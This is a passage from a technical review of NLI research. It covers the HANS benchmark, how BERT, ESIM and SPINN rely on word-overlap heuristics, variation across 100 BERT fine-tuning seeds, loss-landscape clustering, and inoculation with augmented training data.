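McCoy and colleagues expected different designs to favour different heuristics. A model that ignores word order can use only the lexical overlap heuristic. A recurrent network reads words in sequence, which might make it prone to the subsequence heuristic, and a network that builds sentences from grammatical units might be prone to the constituent heuristic. They trained one model of each kind (Decomposable Attention, ESIM and SPINN), plus BERT, on MNLI and tested all four on HANS.

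ESIM comes from Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*. It aligns words much as Decomposable Attention does, but its recurrent network first replaces the fixed vector of each word with one that also reflects the words around it. Call these new vectors ā for the premise and b̄ for the hypothesis. The model scores each pair of words by

$$e_{ij}=\bar{a}_i^{T}\,\bar{b}_j$$

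and uses the scores as weights to compute, for each premise word, an average ã of the hypothesis vectors. It then joins four vectors into one:

$$m_i=[\bar{a}_i;\ \tilde{a}_i;\ \bar{a}_i-\tilde{a}_i;\ \bar{a}_i\odot\tilde{a}_i]$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It does the same for the hypothesis. A second recurrent network reads the joined vectors in order, and the model takes the average and the maximum of its outputs for each sentence and passes them to a classifier.

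The vector for "judge" differs between "The judge paid the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" because in the second sentence the network has already processed "paid" when it reaches "judge". The difference ā − ã can therefore reflect a change of role, so ESIM's design allows it to reject a subject-object swap. ESIM scored 88.0% on SNLI. At the time, the only better result came from a version that Chen and colleagues combined with a tree-based network.

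SPINN, introduced in *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding* (Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues, 2016), combines words in an order based on the sentence's grammar. It keeps a stack of finished pieces and has two operations. "Shift" puts the next word on the stack, and "reduce" takes the top two pieces off, merges their vectors into one with a small neural network, and puts the result back. For "the cat sat down" the sequence is shift, shift, reduce (making "the cat"), shift, shift, reduce (making "sat down") and a final reduce that joins the two. A sentence of N words takes 2N − 1 steps and ends with a single vector.

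McCoy and colleagues used a version of SPINN that receives each sentence's grammatical tree from a separate program. It encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. The classifier receives only the two sentence vectors, their difference and their product, so the model can't match individual words across the sentences as ESIM does. For the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced", SPINN merges "near the lawyer" into the phrase about the senator before it adds "danced". It therefore never computes a vector for "the lawyer danced" while encoding the premise, which might help it avoid the subsequence heuristic.

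### The first results

The table shows accuracy on each group of pairs, in percent.

| Model | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
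| BERT | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. Their accuracies, averaged over the groups, were 50.3%, 50.2%, 50.7% and 54.7%. ESIM can use word order, but it did no better than Decomposable Attention. Since the models failed on all three groups, their behaviour fits the broadest heuristic, lexical overlap. Their different designs did not produce the distinct failures one might have expected.

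The averages hide large differences between templates. Here are the fifteen non-entailed types, again with the percentage of correct answers.

| Premise → hypothesis (not entailed) | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap** | | | | |
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
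| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| **Subsequence** | | | | |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
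| The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor → The senator saw the actor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| The senators paid in the office danced → The senators paid in the office | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived → The actors presented the doctors | 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| **Constituent** | | | | |
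| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14 | 2 | 29 | 50 |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned → The doctors resigned | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
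| Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

BERT got none of the subject-object swaps right, and none of the passives whose hypothesis reverses the roles. But it got 100% of the entailed passives right, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". It gave the same answer whether the hypothesis kept the roles or reversed them.

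Part of BERT's much higher score on conjunctions, 39%, seems to come from a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" when the premise contains a conjunction. On the entailed version, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors", BERT scored only 77%. It therefore answered "non-entailment" for 39% of the pairs where that was right and for 23% of the pairs where it was wrong. Its clearest success was rejecting half of the clauses after "unless" and "if" while accepting every clause after words like "because". That distinction depends on the meanings of the words but requires little syntax, and BERT accepted the other clause of the "unless" and "if" sentences every time.

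SPINN did better than Decomposable Attention and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that its trees helped. The gain is small when we take the entailed pairs into account. SPINN answered "non-entailment" for 6% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs, but also for 4% of the entailed ones. For the constituent pairs, the figures were 11% and 7%. Most of its apparent advantage could therefore come from answering "entailment" slightly less often overall.

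In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) trained the same version of SPINN with three kinds of tree. It scored 68.2% on MNLI with trees from a parser, 68.0% with random trees and 68.2% with balanced trees that ignore grammar. In these runs, a recurrent network read the words before the tree combined them. Without that network, the parser's trees raised accuracy by about one point. SPINN can evidently reach its usual MNLI score with very little help from syntax, which is another reason not to assume that syntax caused its few extra correct answers on HANS. Only a test on HANS with random trees could show whether it did.

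### Training data or design

A model might fail on HANS because it can't represent who did what to whom, or because nothing in its training taught it to use that information. For BERT, the second explanation is more likely. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same pretrained model matched verbs with their subjects well, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. Fine-tuning on MNLI is short compared with pretraining, so it probably didn't erase this ability.

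Rajaee and colleagues tested more directly whether the bias comes from pretraining. They had BERT attempt entailment without fine-tuning by filling a blank between the premise and the hypothesis with "yes", "maybe" or "no". BERT got 57.5% of the entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% of the non-entailed pairs right, so it had no strong preference for either answer. After fine-tuning on a labelled sample with the size setting at 32, it got 98.3% and 3.3% right. Fine-tuning therefore produced the bias, and did so very quickly. But before fine-tuning, BERT could hardly do the task. It scored 42.0% on MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%, so it had little opportunity to show a bias.

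### How people do on the same pairs

Some HANS sentences are hard to read. In "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", many readers take "the doctors" as the object of "presented" and have to start again when they reach "arrived". If people fail on such sentences too, a model's failure is weaker evidence that it relies on shortcuts.

McCoy and colleagues had crowdworkers label a sample of HANS pairs, with five people labeling each pair. They averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who didn't know about HANS scored 97%. HANS is therefore harder than MNLI for ordinary readers, but trained readers agree with nearly all of its labels.

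The crowdworkers' errors had a different pattern from the models'. They got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right. A reader who followed the overlap heuristic would have done far better on the entailed pairs, so the heuristic can't explain most of the human errors. The workers were probably misreading difficult sentences or answering too fast.

This comparison leaves out more than half of the participants. Each worker also received ten control pairs, five in which the premise and hypothesis were identical and five in which the hypothesis added "did not". McCoy and colleagues discarded the 105 people who got any of these wrong, leaving 95. The discarded workers had spent 4.2 seconds on each pair and the others 8.9, so the 76% describes people who were paying attention. But the controls wouldn't have removed someone who relied on word overlap, since that person would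 accept the identical sentences and could reject the others because "did not" is new. The selection therefore doesn't explain the even split of errors among the remaining workers.

### Merging two labels into one

McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" only after taking the model's most probable label. This could make a model look worse than it is. For example, a model that gives "entailment" a probability of 40%, "neutral" 35% and "contradiction" 25% is counted as answering "entailment", although its combined probability for non-entailment is 60%.

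This hardly ever happened. The models almost always gave one label more than half the probability, so adding the two non-entailment probabilities made little difference. McCoy and colleagues also merged the labels in the training data and retrained all four models, which still predicted "entailment" nearly every time. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs fell from 16% to 4%, though a difference of this size between single training runs may be chance. Merging the labels after prediction is still common, for example in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025).

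### Template sentences and natural ones

HANS sentences are unlike most of the training data. According to *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021), training sentences often have 20 or 30 words and word pieces, with only one or two shared between premise and hypothesis, while HANS sentences are shorter and the premise and hypothesis share all but one or two. A model might therefore fail on HANS for reasons unrelated to overlap.

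Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object more specifically that word overlap is relevant to entailment, whereas a film director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing almost any word of the hypothesis with an unrelated one would break the entailment. They call such a feature necessary but not sufficient. A good model has to use overlap, and goes wrong only if it ignores everything else. A test for this error has to hold the overlap fixed and change something else in the sentence, such as by adding "probably" or a passive. If the model then fails, it may be because it doesn't understand the added element, which may be rare in MNLI.

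Joshi and colleagues compared models' accuracy on HANS with their accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. BERT got 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs right in HANS and 82.5% in MNLI. RoBERTa-large, a bigger and more thoroughly pretrained version of BERT, got 56.2% and 93.6%. On this evidence, the overlap problem seems much smaller in natural sentences than in HANS.

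But the heuristic applies only when the overlap is complete, not whenever it exceeds 80%. To separate the two cases, Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT and a smaller RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on human-written SNLI pairs grouped by degree of overlap.

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
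| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| Above 0% and below 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |

With complete overlap, the models failed on human-written sentences about as badly as BERT had on HANS. One such pair is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and "The young man is giving the old man a hug". Wrong labels may explain some of the low scores, since Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI contains noisy examples, particularly in rare groups like this one. But noise is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 83.0% to 13.3%, and unfamiliar templates can't explain it.

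The result also shows that the problem is narrow, since a single new word is often enough for the model to get the answer right, as when "Two men in wheelchairs" becomes "Two women in wheelchairs". This probably explains the high scores that Joshi and colleagues found, since many of their MNLI pairs had a word or two that didn't match. When overlap was low, the models made the opposite error, rejecting many true conclusions because the hypothesis used different words. HANS can't detect this error because all of its pairs have complete overlap.

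### Whether the models really use the heuristic

A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic must answer "entailment" throughout HANS, but a model could also do so for another reason, such as answering "entailment" for any pair of short, simple sentences. HANS alone can't rule out such explanations because it has no pairs with lower overlap for comparison. The SNLI results are better evidence for the heuristic because the models' answers changed sharply when overlap became complete.

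To look for evidence of the heuristic in a model's reasoning, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, estimated how the model's confidence in an answer would change if one training pair were missing. They applied this method to a BERT model trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs and to 30 pairs from HANS. To check the estimates, they removed the 10% of the training data with the most positive influence on an answer and retrained the model. Its confidence fell by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

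BERT correctly accepted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that supported this answer most included "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". None of the examples Han and colleagues list for this answer shows how the passive works. They all have high overlap between premise and hypothesis, so BERT may have reached the right answer by using the overlap shortcut.

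Han and colleagues then measured how strongly influence depends on overlap. For each test pair, they plotted the influence of every training pair against its overlap and fitted a curve. The curve bends more when the training pairs that most support the answer and those that most oppose it both mostly have high overlap. The average bend was 3.28 (in thousandths) for HANS pairs that BERT labelled "entailment" and 0.65 for ordinary MNLI pairs. When they added "not" to the hypotheses of entailed HANS pairs, the average bend fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and training pairs with negations became more influential.

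*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reports a similar result for wrong answers. The method finds the influential training pairs, then highlights the words in them that mattered most. When the model wrongly labelled a HANS pair "entailment", the highlighted words were often ones that the training premise and hypothesis shared. Highlighting words in the HANS pairs would not have helped, because every word of a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise.

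Neither result proves that overlap determined the answer. Han and colleagues call their evidence necessary but not sufficient. The average bend was 3.30 for the HANS pairs that BERT labelled "non-entailment", practically the same as for "entailment", so high-overlap training pairs were about as influential when BERT rejected the hypothesis. They may have been influential because they resemble HANS pairs, whatever rule the model was following.

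It is equally hard to infer that a model which avoids the heuristic has learned syntax. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compares many fine-tuned BERT models. Those that did better on a heuristic's non-entailed pairs tended to do worse on its entailed pairs. For lexical overlap, models that did better on the non-entailed pairs also tended to score higher on MNLI. For the constituent heuristic, such models tended to score lower on MNLI and most of the other tests, which suggests that they had not learned the syntax needed to recognise a clause as a unit.

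## One hundred training runs on the same data

When BERT is fine-tuned, the classifier on top starts with random weights and the training pairs come in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so a new seed produces a different model even when the data and settings stay the same. McCoy and colleagues tested a single BERT model in the first HANS paper, then trained 100 on MNLI for *BERTs of a feather*. All 100 started from the same pretrained weights and went through the training set three times.

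The models hardly differed on MNLI's development set. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. All 100 labeled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. In one of those 526 pairs, the premise describes a man leaving one animal behind and borrowing another, and the hypothesis swaps the animals' names.

On HANS, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. Accuracy varied less on the other non-entailed pairs, from 1% to 14% for subsequence pairs and from 3% to 24% for constituent pairs. The table breaks down the lexical overlap pairs by construction and adds the single model from the first HANS paper.

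| Non-entailed construction | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean | Standard deviation | Single model in the first HANS paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 | 0% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager...") | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 | 25% |
| Relative clause ("...the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 | 18% |
| Conjunction ("...the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 | 39% |
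| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 | 0% |

Non-entailed passives are the exception, because every run failed on them. All 100 models also accepted at least 99% of the entailed passives, in which the hypothesis names the two people in the opposite order from the premise. A model that treated any change in noun order as non-entailment would have rejected these. So even the runs that rejected most swaps had learned neither that rule nor how the passive works.

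### Results that rest on one model

The 0% on swaps in the first HANS paper was accurate for the model tested but not representative of BERT in general. That model scored below the average of the 100 runs on all five constructions. With a different random seed, the same experiment could have given 66% on swaps, and readers might have concluded that BERT handles them fairly well.

The paper's main conclusion still holds, since even the average run did worse than guessing. But the runs vary too much to rank models by differences of a few percentage points. SPINN got 6% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right and BERT got 4%, while BERT's own runs ranged from 1% to 14%. BERT's 12-point drop on the lexical overlap pairs after the labels were merged is also only one standard deviation between runs.

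Averaging over a few runs still leaves considerable uncertainty. If the standard deviation on swaps is 17 points, the mean of five runs has a standard error of almost 8. A new training method that appears to gain 10 points when averaged over five runs might be no better than the old one.

MNLI scores also don't show which runs will do well on HANS. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a test in which the larger version of BERT was pretrained five times with different seeds, and each pretrained version was fine-tuned 20 times. Across the 100 resulting models, the rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was only 0.07. HANS accuracy also differed systematically between the five pretrained versions, as McCoy and colleagues had expected. The paper concludes that such results describe "individual model checkpoints",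 not architectures or learning algorithms.

### The straight line between two models

Training reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error. If each setting of the parameters is a place in a landscape and the loss is its height, a local minimum is a low point from which every small step leads uphill. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that this landscape has many "equally attractive" local minima. If so, chance largely determines which one a run reaches, and models at different minima may perform equally well on MNLI but very differently on HANS.

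Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated the landscape between the same 100 models. Let θ_A and θ_B be the lists of all the parameters of two models. They mixed the two lists in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

The interpolated network is model A at α = 1 and model B at α = 0. At α = 0.5, every parameter is the average of its values in A and B. Each α gives a complete network that can label sentence pairs. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss L of these networks on 512 MNLI pairs, changing α in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1.

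If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier. Its height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds what one would get by drawing a straight line between the losses at the two ends:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

This measure can miss a barrier. Suppose the loss is 1.0 at both ends, falls to 0.2, rises to 0.8 in the middle and falls to 0.2 again before the far end. The loss never exceeds 1.0, so the barrier height is zero, although there are clearly two valleys with a ridge between them. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any part of the line:

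$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le 1}\mathrm{BH}(\theta_\beta,\theta_\gamma)$$

In the example, the gap is 0.6, the height of the ridge above the two low points. A small gap means the two models lie in the same valley, or basin.

The MNLI models did not all end up in one basin, although earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights would. Juneja and colleagues took the five models with the highest accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and the five with the lowest. Lines between models in the same group showed little or no barrier, but lines from one group to the other often crossed a high one. The barrier was in the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, so measuring it did not require HANS.

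They then computed the gap for every pair of the 100 models and used it as a distance in spectral clustering, a method that groups items linked by short distances. The clustering produced one group of 88 models and one of 12. The 12 got 9.6% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right on average, and the 88 got 30.1%. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on these pairs much better than the steepness of the landscape around it did. Steepness is a natural alternative explanation because some researchers associate narrow minima with poor generalization.

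### Two clusters with different shortcuts

Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as behaving like a bag of words. Models in the larger cluster do better on swaps and similar pairs, but they tend to accept any complete clause of the premise as a conclusion. Juneja and colleagues call this cluster syntax-aware because a network has to recognise clauses to apply that heuristic. Such a model may reject "The lawyer visited the doctor" as a conclusion from "The doctor visited the lawyer", and still conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Models that correctly rejected non-entailed constituent pairs like the second example tended to be in the bag-of-words cluster.

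A model that avoids the lexical overlap heuristic may therefore still reason incorrectly, by using grammar to apply a different wrong rule. The larger cluster avoided the heuristic more than the other cluster did, but it still accepted about 70% of the pairs on which the heuristic fails.

The clusters might instead differ because models in the larger one use word positions but no grammar. Juneja and colleagues reject this explanation because the clusters poorly predict accuracy on the subsequence pairs, which should depend on the use of position. This argument is weak, though, because all 100 models scored between 1% and 14% on these pairs, which leaves little variation to predict.

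For paraphrase detection, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on Quora Question Pairs and tested them on PAWS, whose pairs reuse the same words in a different order. The models again formed clusters, and the smaller cluster did worse on PAWS. The scores in the lower half of the table are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed paraphrases and false positives.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
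|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Quora, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |

To check whether the models in the smaller cluster just needed more training, Juneja and colleagues computed the clusters for the paraphrase models at three points during fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre, so one could often tell early in training which cluster a model would end up in.

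More training can improve accuracy on HANS. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) fine-tuned a BERT model for five passes through MNLI instead of three, and the model rejected 86.7% of the swaps, well above the best of the 100 runs. Its MNLI accuracy levelled off early, while its HANS accuracy began to rise much later. The paper also used a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, so the extra training may not be the only reason for the higher score. Either way, the range from 0% to 66% is specific to one training recipe, and BERT can score higher.

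### Whether the minima are equally good

If the minima were equally good for MNLI, the two clusters should have the same MNLI accuracy. They differ by half a percentage point, or about 49 of the 9,815 pairs. This difference is small, but the standard deviation within each cluster is only 0.2 points. The clusters are therefore 2.5 standard deviations apart on MNLI, compared with 1.9 on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

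Juneja and colleagues argue against the explanation that the clusters differ only in overall quality, with worse models doing worse on everything. They point out that all 12 bag-of-words models were at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on the lexical overlap pairs, but some were only 1.0 below on MNLI. The gap between 1.3 and 1.0 is small. The negative correlation between accuracy on the constituent pairs and on MNLI is better evidence, since a difference in overall quality would have made it positive.

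The objection is harder to dismiss for the paraphrase models. Their clusters differ by seven standard deviations on ordinary Quora pairs but by only 2.4 on PAWS, and Juneja and colleagues accept that word order may not best describe what separates the clusters. They also measured accuracy and convexity gaps on the same validation pairs, which may exaggerate the link between them.

One basin is slightly better for MNLI, and training ended there in 88 of the 100 runs, so "equally attractive" is too strong. The advantage is very small, which may explain why the other 12 runs settled in the worse basin. The clusters also explain only part of the variation. Accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs has a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger cluster and 12 points across all the models, so most of the differences between runs arise inside a single basin.

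Juneja and colleagues could join a model from one cluster to a model from the other by a curved path on which the MNLI loss stayed almost constant, so the minima are not fully separate. The barrier appears only on the straight path between the models. Along the curved path, the loss on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rose to a peak, so many parameter settings do as well on MNLI as the better models that training finds, but worse on HANS.

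A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same thing. Renumbering a network's neurons consistently doesn't change its output, but averaging the renumbered network with the original would mix unrelated neurons. Juneja and colleagues ran a program to look for such renumberings between their models, and it found none that were needed. *BUMP* (2026) reports that Theus and colleagues (2025) were the first to remove the barriers between separately trained transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, by allowing a wider class of rearrangements. That method might also lower some of the barriers between the MNLI models, although these models are unlikely to differ by a rearrangement because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

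*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) tested transformers for images and text and found that models joined by a low-loss line generalized better. But such a line does not guarantee better generalization, since the bag-of-words models trained on MNLI are also well connected to one another.

The clusters depend on the pretrained model and how it is fine-tuned. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI had barriers of similar size but formed no clear clusters, and they did much better on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. With BERT, the clusters mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Training the classifier alone has a single basin, so every run starts full fine-tuning from about the same place. The extra step changed accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs only slightly, which is another sign that the clusters aren't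 the main source of the variation.

### Where the runs diverge inside the network

The internal vectors of two models may show that they work differently even when their MNLI scores don't. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compares ways of measuring the distance between such vectors, using several collections of models, including the 100 BERT runs. Distances computed on ordinary data sometimes predicted differences in out-of-distribution accuracy, but on one collection no measure did better than chance.

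In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) asked at which layer the good and bad runs start to differ. They took the ten models with the highest accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and the ten with the lowest, and stitched them together in pairs. A stitched model uses the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of another, without further training. If both models represent sentences the same way where they are joined, the stitched model should still work.

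Joining two models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy on MNLI, regardless of their groups. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the lower model, joining a good run to a bad one caused a large drop, while joining two models from the same group still had almost no effect. A direct statistical comparison of the vectors also showed that the difference was in the later layers. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs build the same useful features first, and that only the last layers determine whether a model relies on overlap or on syntax. Some of the early agreement is expected, since the lower layers of all 100 models began with identical weights.

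Bhaskar and colleagues found similar variation inside one model. Each BERT layer runs twelve attention operations, called heads. The researchers switched off half of the network's heads and other components, using a procedure designed to preserve the model's predictions, and repeated this with twelve seeds. Every reduced network stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but the networks failed on different parts of HANS. One rejected 41.4% of the swaps and 18.0% of the clauses after "if", while another rejected 19.5% of the swaps and 50.2% of the clauses.

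The same nine heads were in every reduced network, including much smaller ones that labeled almost every non-entailed pair as entailed, so the network does not seem to contain separate sets of heads for the shortcut and for better reasoning. Four of the nine link words that occur in both premise and hypothesis, which an overlap heuristic needs. Yet when Bhaskar and colleagues removed three of the nine from the full model, its accuracy on swaps fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The model evidently needs to match the repeated words before it can detect that their roles have changed.

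This suggests a simpler account of the variation between runs. All of them may learn to detect overlap, and the better ones may then add heads that combine this information with word order. Bhaskar and colleagues studied only a few fully trained models, so they did not test whether the 100 runs differ in this way.

### Variation from pretraining and in newer models

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained network. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the pretraining instead, which is practical only with very small models. They pretrained 278 transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them, and then fine-tuned each one to compute an angle between four cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, and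 the test examples mixed cities from both.

The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed affected accuracy much less, except in models of middling quality. Training a poor model to reproduce a good model's internal vectors improved its accuracy after fine-tuning, but training it to imitate the good model's outputs did not. Copying the vectors also helped Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, raising its accuracy on two-step questions from 25.6% to 40.3%.

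The pretraining seed was decisive in this experiment, whereas with BERT the fine-tuning seed alone could move accuracy on swaps from 0% to 66%. These results are compatible because fine-tuning will usually reach the same solution if the pretrained network strongly favours it. BERT may be more like Yang and Park's middling models, for which the fine-tuning seed also mattered.

Newer models also vary after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a Llama model with about a billion parameters could score 0.73 or 0.82 on a test of harmful answers, depending only on the seed. Larger models may vary less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions of larger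 models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. The models agreed most on frequent words and function words such as "the" and "by", and least on rare words and content words such as nouns and verbs.

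## Adding swapped and passive sentences to the training data

If models accept subject-object swaps because MNLI contains too few counterexamples, adding some should help. To test this, McCoy and colleagues used the thirty HANS templates to generate 30,000 new pairs that do not appear in HANS. They then retrained their four models on MNLI plus these pairs. BERT and ESIM labelled nearly all of HANS correctly, and SPINN got at least 90% of each group right. Only Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, still failed on pairs that depend on it.

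These models can therefore learn to handle HANS. But the training and test pairs came from the same templates, so a model could have memorised the label for each template. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty categories and testing the model on those six.

BERT did well on some of the categories left out of the added pairs. It rejected every subject-object swap, 97% of the non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases and 84% of those with relative clauses. It scored 0% on passives. It rejected every entailed passive when the only passives in the added pairs were non-entailed, and accepted every non-entailed passive when the only ones added were entailed. It had apparently learned to give the same answer for any passive premise. In another of the five experiments, which left out clauses after words such as "unless" and "because",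 BERT rejected nearly all such clauses, whether or not they followed from the premise.

The added pairs also improved BERT's results on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons, which use the same words in both sentences. Before the new training, BERT correctly labeled 28% of the short non-entailed comparisons and 26% of the long ones. Afterward, it correctly labeled 73% of the short ones but only 33% of the long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

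### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of experiment into a general method. They fine-tune a trained model on a small number of examples from a challenge set, then test it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the model may be unable to handle them. A lower score on the original test set suggests that the two datasets conflict, for example because one label is much more common in the challenge set.

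They applied the method to the tests by Naik and colleagues. ESIM recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy after training on only 100 examples with "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis. Decomposable Attention recovered too, since a model doesn't need word order to ignore a fixed phrase. Misspelled words remained difficult for both models.

A quick recovery can be misleading, though. After 100 examples, ESIM also caught up on a test of numerical reasoning, but its ordinary score fell, and it can hardly have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly label more than 80% of that test. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

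In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) made the training sentences differ from the test sentences in a controlled way. They studied comparisons of numbers and the alternation between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". For the alternation, they built pairs from MNLI sentences and sorted them by length and grammatical complexity. BERT had trouble generalizing from one level of complexity to another, and needed a wide variety of complex sentences in training. On number comparisons, it failed when the test used a different range of numbers from the training data. Neither problem shows up when training and test pairs come from the same generator.

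### Two explanations for BERT's failure

Min and colleagues proposed two hypotheses for why BERT fails on HANS after ordinary training. According to the missed connection hypothesis, BERT already extracts who did what to whom, but training on MNLI doesn't teach it to use this information for entailment. If so, a few examples of one construction should be enough to fix this, and the benefit should spread to other constructions.

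According to the representational inadequacy hypothesis, pretraining leaves BERT without some of the syntax it needs. BERT would then have to learn from scratch how each construction affects entailment. That would take many more examples, and training on one construction would help little with the others. Each hypothesis could be true for different parts of syntax.

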